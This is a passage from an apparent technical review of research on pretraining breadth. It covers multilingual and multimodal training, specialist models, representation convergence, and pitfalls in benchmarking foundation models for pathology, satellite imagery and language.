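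The formula assumes that every language gets the same amount of training text and leaves out the effect of repeating text. Both are problems for languages with few written sources. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) accounted for repetition and tested mixture-of-experts models. Some layers in these models contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only one of them. Adding experts therefore lets the model store more without much more computation per token.

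They trained models on 12 or 200 languages and compared the loss on the same 12 languages after equal amounts of training text in each. The extra 188 languages raised the loss by 0.080 in models with no added experts, 0.065 with 4 experts, 0.032 with 16 and 0.014 with 32. These increases mean that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 8% without added experts and by just over 1% with 32. The increase in loss was 83% smaller with 32 added experts than with none, which is good evidence that languages compete for storage, because the models differed mainly in how much they could store. When the team repeated the comparison at one model size with three random seeds, the reductions were 84%, 83% and 66%.

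The penalty also depends on how long training lasts. In the largest models of the main experiments, with 590 million parameters active per token, the 200-language mixture at first gave a lower loss on the 12 languages than the 12-language mixture. It became worse only later in training, and with 32 experts this happened after about 2.7 times as much compute. Multilingual starting weights similarly helped early and then lost their advantage.

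An average can hide declines in particular languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded a 32-expert model from 50 to 200 languages, it took 1.92 times the compute to restore the average loss on the original 50. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before. A run with 2.32 times the compute restored all of them, though less might have been enough. Both figures are well below the factor of 3.8 from the earlier formula, at least partly because the new languages had little text and received small, rather than equal, shares of the training.

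Researchers still disagree about whether the number of languages is itself the problem. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) kept English at 40% of a fixed 100-billion-token budget and added languages to the rest. It attributes the losses mainly to limited capacity and to the quality and distribution of the data, and proposes the name "curse of capacity". *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of the representation space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to keep an ideal structure. It also finds that real models get worse as languages are added. The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may not find it, and a model also needs parameters to store each language's words and grammar.

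### A specialist model and its general base

Developers now rarely train specialist models from random weights, because general models are so capable. A fair test therefore compares a specialist with the general model it started from. Prompts also affect the comparison, because specialist training can teach a model the answer format used in a test, while a general model has to get the format from its instructions.

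In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, made the first of these comparisons for social media. To build the RedOne model, they continued pretraining the general model Qwen2.5 on 20 billion tokens of social-media and general text, fine-tuned it on examples of specific tasks, and then trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones.

| Model | General tests | Social-media tests | Social-media translation |
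|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 63.0 | 52.9 | 40.6 |
| RedOne, 7 billion parameters | 63.8 | 66.9 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 71.7 | 58.9 | 43.4 |
| RedOne, 32 billion parameters | 73.7 | 69.0 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 61.4 | 50.2 |

RedOne improved a lot on social-media tests without getting worse on general ones. Even the smaller version beat OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on the social-media tests, although much stronger general models have appeared since. But on one task about gender, the smaller model's score fell from 88.1 to 70.5 and the larger model's from 90.7 to 81.9.

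Most of the improvement came from examples of the tasks. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the continued pretraining and kept the other two stages, the smaller model scored 65.0 on social media. The 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining therefore added only about 2 of the 14 points.

For a closer comparison, the team fine-tuned the smaller RedOne and the smaller Qwen2.5 separately on each of six tasks, giving both models the same labelled examples. RedOne then led by 0.3 to 2.2 points on five tasks and by 8 points on the sixth, which involves matching posts with search queries. On the task of picking out highlighted words in comments, Qwen2.5 scored 33.8 and RedOne 74.7 without task-specific fine-tuning, but 78.4 and 79.1 with it. The general model had lacked the conventions of this task, which it could learn from examples, more than it had lacked deeper knowledge of social media. Fine-tuning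 similarly narrowed the gap between general and specialist models of pulse signals.

Another experiment tested whether a specialist model still needs general data. The team kept all examples of three social-media tasks out of the fine-tuning data. Models trained on both general and social-media data did better on these unseen tasks than models trained on social-media data alone, and the difference was clearer in larger models. General data may preserve skills that a new task requires, such as following unfamiliar instructions. But the mixed training set was apparently larger as well as more varied, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and variety, and Zhao and colleagues say the effect needs further study.

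### Architectures tuned to one kind of text

All these comparisons vary the text and keep the network's design roughly constant. But the standard transformer may suit some kinds of text better than others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, tested this by changing the activation functions, the simple functions that a network applies to individual numbers between its layers of weighted sums.

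Their method has two phases:

1. Several small language models train on one kind of text. They have separate weights but share two adjustable curves, each made of straight lines between 64 points. Sharing keeps the curves from fitting the quirks of a single model.
2. The software freezes the curves and discards the weights. A new model with these curves then trains from scratch on the same kind of text or another.

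Only 128 numbers pass from the first phase to the second. That is far too few to store facts or vocabulary, but they can still change how easily the new model learns.

The team trained more than 6,000 models on seven datasets of ordinary English, computer code and school mathematics. Curves tuned on each dataset improved learning on that dataset. Those tuned on ordinary language also worked well on code and did about as well as the standard curves on mathematics. Those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard curves on language and code, and most didn't transfer well even between types of mathematics question. Curves tuned on text with the tokens in random order worked very poorly, so the useful ones must reflect the structure of the text and not just how often each token occurs.

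Specialisation helped more on narrower tasks. Tuned curves raised accuracy by 1.3% in a model trained on many types of mathematics question, and by 3.5% to 7.5% in models trained on a single type. A general model may therefore lose some efficiency because one design has to serve many kinds of text. This loss is separate from competition for storage, and adding parameters might not remove it. Teney and colleagues tested only models with 40 to 120 million parameters, so it is unclear how large the loss is in the models people use.

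## Text, images and video trained in one model

Languages that share a model compete for its parameters, and images could compete with text even more. But images could also teach a model things that people rarely write down. Results from most models that handle both can't settle whether images help or hurt, because developers usually add images to a finished language model. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead trained single models from random weights on text, captioned images, video and recordings of moving robots.

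The default image encoder is a pretrained, frozen copy of SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned web images and turns each image into 256 tokens. The new network therefore receives image features already shaped partly by captions. Using raw pixels instead gave slightly better text results but worse generated images.

### One network, two objectives

For text, the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

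L_text = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

For images and video frames, it learns to remove noise, using a method called flow matching. The software mixes the image's tokens z with random noise ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t) × ε + t × z

The network receives z_t and predicts the difference z − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. Suppose one number in the image is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is then −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, which takes −0.1 back to 0.8. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes 25 steps, each in the direction it predicts. Training minimises L_text + 3 × L_image.

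Besides attention, each layer of the network has a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. Tong and colleagues let text and images share attention but gave each its own feed-forward weights. This raised the parameter count from 1.5 to 2.3 billion without adding computation, since each token uses only one of the two sets.

A mixture of experts replaces this fixed division with a learned one. The main version has 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 for each token. Tong and colleagues counted an expert as a text expert if the router chose it for text tokens more than three times as often as for image tokens, and as an image expert if the reverse was true. Most experts specialised in text, especially in the early layers, while later layers had more image experts and more that handled both. The model used largely the same experts for describing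 images as for generating them.

The table shows the effect of adding these choices one after another. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The image score measures how well generated images match detailed prompts.

| Design | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Image score (higher is better) |
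|---|---|---|
| Everything shared, older image encoder | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward weights | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 as the image encoder | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Training on images probably contributed little to the large drop in perplexity in the last row. The mixture-of-experts model has 13.5 billion parameters in total, and using experts also helps models trained on text alone.

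### Text performance with and without images

Tong and colleagues tested whether visual data harm language modeling by training every model on 520 billion text tokens and giving some of them a further 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned images worsened it. Every mixture did slightly worse than text alone on a separate collection of notes that was less similar to the training text.

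Tong and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the captions being written differently from web pages, and not from the images. They found that the caption sets least similar to the web text hurt perplexity most. They compared only three sets, but the video result also supports their conclusion.

They also compared models trained on one modality with models trained on both, at a budget of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

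| Measure | Model type | One modality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, web text | Ordinary | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Perplexity, web text | Mixture of experts | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| FID, images | Ordinary | 41.5 | 39.3 |
| FID, images | Mixture of experts | 39.8 | 39.2 |

Joint training improved performance on images in both types of model. Performance on text improved by about 2% in the ordinary model but fell by a similar amount in the mixture of experts. Image tokens may take up experts that text would otherwise use, whereas separate feed-forward weights reserve a fixed share for text.

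Text and images also need different amounts of data as models grow. In ordinary models, the best amount of training data rose with compute C as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images. By extrapolation, the best ratio of image to text data would be about 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. One model size therefore can't be ideal for both. With a mixture of experts, the exponents were closer, at 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images.

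### Robot navigation and questions about images

The strongest results for breadth come from two narrower tasks. In the navigation task, the model receives four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command written as text, and predicts the next view. A planner uses these predictions to compare 120 sequences of movements, then averages the five whose predicted final views look most like the goal. The score is the error in the resulting path.

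Tong and colleagues started with 50 billion tokens of navigation data and added another 50 billion tokens of either navigation data or a different kind of data. Plain video reduced the error most. Text and captioned images also helped more than additional navigation data did.

In another experiment, they fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance barely improved above about 1%. They conclude that the model learns to predict movement mostly from general data and needs navigation data only for the final adjustment.

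One per cent is still 2 billion tokens, or roughly 1.5 million examples if each has five images and about 1,280 tokens. The rest of the mixture wasn't entirely general, since it included video clips with written descriptions of the action that leads from one clip to the next. The planning test also used recordings from RECON, one of the datasets in the navigation training data, so the result doesn't show that 1% would be enough for an unfamiliar robot.

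Results were similar for answering questions about images. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions and 80 billion of video, text or captioned images beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions. By the additive rule, each outside token helped more than an in-domain one. This surprising result could be due to repetition in the question data, since new video could easily help more than another pass over the same questions. The team fine-tuned on a set of about 7 million question-and-answer examples. If the 100 billion tokens came from the same set, they would amount to about 14,000 per example, or many passes over the set.

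### Which way knowledge flows

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a later study from Meta, separates visual understanding (describing images) from visual generation (producing them from text). Its experiments keep the training data for one ability at 50 billion tokens and add as many as 200 billion tokens of data for another.

- Adding text improved both understanding and generation, including the generation of images without any prompt.
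- Adding understanding data improved generation but made language slightly worse.
- Adding generation data made little difference to language or understanding.

Extra training alone can't explain the improvement. Each addition increased the total amount of training, which could by itself improve a model, but adding the same amount of generation data brought no such improvement.

A more controlled experiment used about a million computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from either the understanding data or the generation data, and kept it in the other. Colour and shape didn't transfer in either direction, so a model that had learned to recognise yellow objects still couldn't draw them. Size, number and spatial relations transferred from understanding to generation, but only number transferred the other way, and only slightly.

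Models that had already drawn the missing colours and shapes still learned to recognise them faster, when fine-tuned on them, than models that had never encountered them. Their average accuracy during fine-tuning was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. A test without fine-tuning would not have shown this benefit, much as linear probes did not show the benefit of starting pulse models from general weights.

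These results suggest that a joint model needs much less image-generation data than text. In runs with 13.5 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, increasing text from 50% to 70% of the mixture and cutting image-generation data from 25% to 5% raised language accuracy from 52.9% to 54.3% and the visual understanding score from 41.4 to 43.1. Visual-understanding data stayed at 25%. Generated images matched their prompts slightly better, although the loss on image generation rose from 0.261 to 0.272.

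### When modalities compete

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also varied how complex the second modality was. Compared with training on text alone, adding photographs raised text perplexity by 0.075, adding video raised it by 0.052, and adding solid-colour images lowered it by 0.211. Similarly, text made of repeated letters helped image generation more than real text did.

The study interprets this as a balance between two effects: the modalities help each other, but complex data use up capacity. But a solid-colour image can't teach a model anything about English, so at least the gain from those images must come from some side effect on training rather than from shared knowledge. Video and photographs raise perplexity by well under 1%, and the study used only one random seed, so this result may not conflict with Tong and colleagues' finding that video is harmless.

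Sharing parameters had a larger effect. These tests paired web text with solid colours, and photographs with repeated letters, and compared the results with those from training on one modality.

| Parts shared by text and images | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, feed-forward and final normalisation | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Attention and final normalisation | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
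| Final normalisation only | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| None of these | About 0 | About 0 |

The same pair of modalities can therefore help or hurt each other depending on the architecture. Separate feed-forward weights don't remove all competition between them, since the model that got worse with photographs already had such weights.

Training on text and images together from the start worked better than adding images later, whereas in many of the earlier cases broad pretraining followed by in-domain pretraining worked best. The study compared 13.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of image tokens. The model that received images only after 60% of training did worse on language (51.8% against 52.9%) and on visual understanding (40.7 against 41.4). In smaller models, a longer language-only phase left the image-specific weights less active and reduced attention to image tokens,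 which the researchers call "vision laziness".

### What the theorems assume

There are proofs on both sides of the question. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, consider a model that turns its inputs into a representation and then predicts a label from it. They measure the quality of a representation g by

η(g) = (lowest error achievable from g) − (error of the true solution)

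and prove that, with m labelled examples,

error(more modalities) − error(fewer) ≤ η(more) − η(fewer) + terms that shrink as 1/√m

With enough data, the set of modalities with the better representation gives better performance. The proof assumes a smooth, bounded loss and a class of models that includes the true solution. It also assumes that a model with more modalities can always ignore the extra ones, and that training finds the best fit to the data.

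Extra modalities also make the model more complex, which costs more when data are scarce. If C measures complexity, Huang and colleagues recommend adding modalities when

reduction in training loss ≥ √(C_more / m) − √(C_fewer / m)

Suppose C rises from 100 to 400 and the training loss falls by 0.05. The right-hand side is then 10/√m, which is 0.1 with 10,000 examples and 0.01 with a million. It drops below 0.05 only above 40,000 examples, so by this rule the extra modality is worth adding only beyond that point. The rule compares upper bounds on the error, so it doesn't guarantee that the error itself will be lower. Huang and colleagues prove that adding modalities gives a representation at least as good, but only for a special case where everything is linear.

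Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, drop the assumption that training finds the best fit. They study a network with a separate one-layer encoder for each of two modalities, which adds up the outputs to predict a label. Each class has a distinctive feature in both modalities, but in a small fraction μ of examples the feature is too weak to use. Trained on modality 1 alone, the network ends up with an error of about μ₁. Trained on both, it usually learns each class's feature from only one modality, and its error is about

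p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

where p₁ and p₂ are each modality's chances of winning and add up to about 1. If μ₁ is 4%, μ₂ is 10% and modality 1 wins 70% of the time, the error is 5.8%, worse than the 4% from modality 1 alone. If weak features occur independently, a network that used both properly could get the error down to about 0.4%.

Which encoder learns its feature first depends partly on the random starting weights. Early in training, an encoder's match with a feature grows at a rate proportional to a power of its current value, so small leads become large. If the rate is proportional to the cube, one encoder might start at 0.12 and the other at 0.10, and when the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.18. By then the network can predict the training labels from the first encoder, so little error remains to train the second. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*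 (2023) proves a related result, that joint training can learn fewer features from each modality than separate training does.

Both of Huang's theorems concern supervised learning with all the modalities available at test time, so they don't directly describe the models of Tong and colleagues, in which text and images each have their own training objective. Predicting the next word well doesn't reduce the error on a noisy image, so one modality can't make learning from the other unnecessary in the same way. In those models, text and images compete mainly for parameters.

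*A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) identifies two conditions, connection and heterogeneity, under which learning from several modalities is provably better than learning from one. Its simplest example is a problem that is hard to learn from one modality but trivial to learn from two, even though each modality determines the other.

### Do separate models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained on different modalities are converging on the same representation. If so, the choice of modality would matter less as models grew. In their view, images and text are both partial records of the same world, and models that solve more tasks have fewer representations to choose from, so they converge on a model of the world itself. They acknowledge that different sensors may never give identical representations, since touch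 can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured how closely vision and language models align, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, it compared the 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation of the images with the 10 nearest in a language model's representation of the captions. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Language models that predicted text better also aligned more closely with vision models, although they had never processed an image.

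Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more images to choose neighbours from. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for pairs of models from the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew.

The size of the collection changes what the score measures. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, so two models can agree just by placing cars near other cars. With millions of items, a car's nearest neighbours in a vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% at every collection size instead of the nearest 10, agreement stayed stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. Better language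 models and richer captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement, and the link between language ability and alignment levelled off for recent models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a partly different conclusion. As Koepke and colleagues summarise it, correcting similarity measures for chance and network size removes most of the evidence that whole representations converge, but agreement between close neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbours in such a small collection aren't really close, so this agreement also reflects broad categories. Alignment also depends on the choice of images. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measured how much vision models agree about individual images and used this to select images that raise or lower the alignment between vision and language.

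Koepke and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, which found that alignment depends on how much information the modalities share and how much is unique to each. The caption "a red car" leaves out the car's angle, its reflections and the street behind it. A larger language model can't recover those details from the caption, so a task that depends on them still needs images.

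## Why generality is hard to measure

Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between vision and language models nearly disappeared when they tested the same models on a larger collection. Comparisons of broad and narrow pretraining can be just as sensitive to the choice of test. The same encoder can look general or specialised depending on the model it is compared with, the score, the adaptation method and the test images.

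### Weak baselines

A pretrained model can look impressive because it was compared with a weak baseline. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* that many papers on specialist models compared them only with other pretrained models. The team instead tested specialist models for DNA, satellite images and time series against models trained only on each task's labelled data.

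For DNA and satellite images, they automated the work an engineer would do to design a small network for a new task. Their procedure, DASHA, starts from a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters over its input:

1. A search method sets the width of each layer's filters and the spacing between the points they read. Wide spacing lets a small filter combine distant parts of a DNA sequence.
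2. A second method tries 200 combinations of learning rate and other training settings for up to 20 passes through the data, and drops weak ones early.
3. The best combination trains for 200 passes.
4. If there are several starting networks, the software repeats these steps for each and keeps the one with the best validation score.

For time series, they used linear autoregression, a very old method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

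x_t = c + a_1 × x_(t−1) + a_2 × x_(t−2) + … + a_p × x_(t−p)

Auto-ARIMA, software that fits this family of models automatically, usually considers at most about five earlier values. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512 in most cases and chose the number, p, with a statistical criterion that penalises extra weights.

| Tasks | Measure | Standard baseline | Tuned baseline | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
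| 18 on DNA | Average score (higher is better) | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| 9 on satellite images | Average score (higher is better) | 73.97 | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| 28 on time series | Average error (lower is better) | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The best satellite model beat the standard baseline by 4.8 points but the tuned baseline by only about 1 point. In time series, the best pretrained model had 40% less error than Auto-ARIMA but only 2% less than the tuned baseline, which has at most 513 parameters. With only a fifth of the labelled data, where pretraining should help most, at most two pretrained models beat the supervised baseline in each of the three domains.

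The comparison was fair to the pretrained satellite models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each one with four learning rates and, following earlier papers, chose among the rates without held-out validation data, which if anything favours those models. But the study used each benchmark's own test set, so it doesn't show how well the tuned baselines would perform on data from a new instrument.

Tuning raised the DNA baseline's score by 0.07, while the cardiac model CSFM outscored networks trained from scratch by 0.03 to 0.04. The two scores use different measures, but leads of that size are weak evidence that a model is better unless its competitors were also carefully tuned.

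### Model size

A result at one model size may not hold at another. Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, shrank two families of image networks from a few million parameters to 17,000, small enough for a microcontroller. They fine-tuned the networks to detect objects in colour images and tested them on infrared images from the same dataset. Above about 100,000 parameters, the advantage of starting from ImageNet weights rather than random ones tended to grow with model size. Below that, it varied unpredictably around zero.

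For the larger networks, the most reliable choice was to start from weights trained on ImageNet and then on COCO's labelled objects. In tests on colour images from another dataset, this advantage also shrank as the networks got smaller, and it reversed for a few of the smallest.

A tiny network may not have room to keep general features while it learns a task. Tuning could also partly explain the result, because Muralidharan and colleagues trained the pretrained layers at a tenth of the learning rate they used for randomly initialized weights, regardless of network size. At larger scales, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* that mid-sized pathology models were at least as robust as larger ones.

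### Traces of the instrument

The simplest test for a device signature is to freeze the encoder and train a classifier to predict the device from its output. High accuracy shows that the output contains information about the device, but not that this information affects a diagnosis. A second test is to check whether each image's nearest neighbours in the representation show similar things or come from the same source.

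PathoROB, a benchmark for pathology models, uses both tests. It contains about 100,000 small image tiles from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with several partners, classifiers could identify the hospital from the representations of 20 models with 88% to 98% accuracy. For the neighbour test, PathoROB calculates a robustness index:

RI = Σ SO / (Σ SO + Σ OS)

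SO counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with another tissue class from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has 11 neighbours: seven tumour tiles from A, three tumour tiles from B and one healthy tile from A. The first seven are left out because either their tissue class or their hospital could explain why they are close. That leaves an SO of 3 and an OS of 1, so SO / (SO + OS) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. PathoROB adds up the counts for all tiles before dividing.

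*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the index and traced the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier. When the classifier chose the wrong cancer type using the model Phikon-v2, over 95% of the neighbouring tiles responsible for the error came from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. If hospitals made no difference, the figure would have been 20%.

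In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026), Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens calculated the index for 20 pathology models and a DINOv2 model trained on photographs. The results below are for Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from two hospitals. The accuracy figures are for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

| Model | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
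|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| DINOv2 | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

Tumour accuracy alone would not show the difference between UNI2-h and GenBio-PathFM. But the index doesn't measure usefulness, since DINOv2 has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

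The index has another weakness. On Camelyon it uses only 11 neighbours per tile, and for the pathology models between 54% and 90% of tiles had no informative neighbour among them. The index therefore compares models on different tiles. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that is defined for every tile:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to the five nearest tiles of each type. If d_SO is 0.2 and d_OS is 0.3, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A positive margin means that tissue matters more than hospital. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has many more tiles for which hospital matters at least as much as tissue.

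To test whether this affects predictions, Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on datasets in which hospital and tumour label were increasingly correlated. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on tiles from the two training hospitals and 0.64 on tiles from other hospitals.

More pretraining data seems to help, but not reliably. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across PathoROB's 20 models. But Hibou-L, pretrained on more than a million slides, had the lowest median margin of the 20 models that Grisi and colleagues tested. These results don't separate the scanner's effect from that of other factors.

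*The View From Space* (Demilt, LaHaye and Tenneson, 2025) collected images of 600 places in Indiana from several satellites, all at the same resolution. It tested two frozen models: Prithvi, pretrained on one product that merges Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, and DOFA, pretrained on many sensors.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified the source of an image patch with 90.7% accuracy from Prithvi's representation and 88.7% from DOFA's. A nearest-neighbour classifier reversed the ranking, with 85.6% for Prithvi and 91.1% for DOFA. Pretraining on many sensors hadn't removed the source signature, and which model had the stronger one depended on the classifier.

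Demilt and colleagues also found each place's ten nearest neighbours separately for each satellite. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 carry nearly identical sensors, but their lists shared only 18% of neighbours when the researchers used Prithvi and 22% when they used DOFA. Some of the disagreement may come from clouds or crop growth, since the satellites took their images on different days.

A strong source signature doesn't always make a representation less useful. With DOFA, between 69% and 72% of a patch's ten nearest neighbours shared its main crop type, whichever optical source the images came from. The signature matters more when someone searches a mixed archive or applies a classifier to a new sensor, as in the GeoCrossBench tests.

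### What a single score hides

Even with good baselines, the winner can depend on how people combine the results. The scores in this table are invented:

| Task | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Organ | 95 | 85 |
| Tumour, familiar scanner | 94 | 84 |
| Tumour grade | 70 | 72 |
| Gene mutation | 64 | 66 |
| Tumour, new scanner | 52 | 61 |
| **Mean** | **75.0** | 73.6 |
| **Tasks won** | 2 | **3** |
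| **Worst score** | 52 | **61** |

A has the higher mean, but B scores higher on more tasks, and its lowest score is higher than A's. Without the organ task, B would also have the higher mean, 70.75 to 70.

In the DNA results of Xu and colleagues, for example, DASHA scored 0.761 on average, against 0.700 for NT-Multispecies, a pretrained model with 500 million parameters, but it lost on 10 of the 18 tasks. DASHA had large leads on some of the ten tasks about histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, and lost the other eight tasks by small margins. A benchmark with fewer histone tasks could have favoured the pretrained model.

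Averages can also hide differences between kinds of shift. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) used labels that record how each ImageNet photograph is unusual, for example in its background or the object's pose. It measured effective robustness on each of ten factors, relative to a model's overall accuracy. CLIP models did better than other models on six factors, including shape and texture, but worse on pose and on partly visible objects.

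The better training source also depended on which visual factor was tested. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's original 400 million pairs were more robust to unusual backgrounds and poses. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Fine-tuning on ImageNet improved results for some factors and worsened them for others. Someone choosing a model for a warehouse robot, which sees objects from odd angles, would therefore learn little from an average over all ten factors.

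Percentage losses can also mislead because they ignore how accurate guessing would be. Grisi and colleagues give the example of two binary classifiers, for which guessing gives 50% accuracy. One falls from 60% to 50% and the other from 95% to 79.2%. Both lose a sixth of their accuracy, but the first is now no better than guessing, while the second has lost about a third of its lead over guessing.

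A model can also be right on average without being right consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this in language models with 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

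C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but this consistency score is only 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family multiplies the scores of its four questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 points. On the family score, they had 92.4% and 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points. When one of the top 12 models made errors in a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions, so the models could evidently do these kinds of task but were sensitive to the details. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these scores probably understate reliability on ordinary easy questions.

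An image encoder normally gives the same output for the same input, so repeating the test adds nothing, but different scans of one sample are much like the variants in a family. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on each of five scanners. With those same five accuracy figures, it could be right on all five scans for 95% of samples, if it fails on the same samples every time, or for only 77% (0.95⁵), if its errors are independent.

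### When fine-tuning reverses a ranking

A linear probe measures what a weighted sum can extract from a representation, while fine-tuning results also depend on how easily the encoder can change. Suppose tissue is diseased when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Encoder A records both features separately. No weighted sum of the two can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, so its probe scores at most 75%. Encoder B has discarded both features but kept a texture that gives the right answer 80% of the time.

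Model B scores higher on the linear probe. During fine-tuning, however, model A only has to learn to combine two features it already has, while model B has to recover them from the pixels. Model A would probably score higher after fine-tuning, especially with few labels.

Dvornek's ultrasound tests had a similar reversal between FetalCLIP and USFM. In tests by Ambsdorf and colleagues, USFM trailed DINOv2 by 34 points with a linear probe but by less than a tenth of a point after fine-tuning.

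Rankings can change even when the encoder stays frozen. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, tested pathology models with three simple classifiers on a collection of 16 datasets:

| Classifier | Midnight-12k | Prov-GigaPath |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| Linear probe | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Few labelled examples | 71.5 | 75.5 |

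Midnight-12k led by 2 points in the linear probe but trailed by 4 points with few labels. If a study reported only one of these tests, the choice of test would determine which model looked better.

### Overlap between training and test data

Overlap is most harmful when the classifier's labelled training data and the test data share patients or images. If a dataset has 100 tiles from each slide and a developer splits the tiles at random, almost every test tile will have neighbours from the same slide in the training set, usually with the same label. A classifier could then score well by recognising the slide without learning anything about the disease. Grisi and colleagues avoided this by excluding neighbours from the same slide. Demilt and colleagues apparently held out patches rather than whole images, so their classifiers may have recognised particular images as well as sensors.

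Splitting the data by patient is not enough to measure generality if the training and test sets come from the same hospitals. A classifier can then rely on features specific to those hospitals, which won't help it elsewhere.

Pretraining data can also include the test images without their labels. In experiments on CLIP, exact copies hardly affected accuracy. Removing close matches to the sketch test lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, but some of the removed images were just useful examples of sketches.

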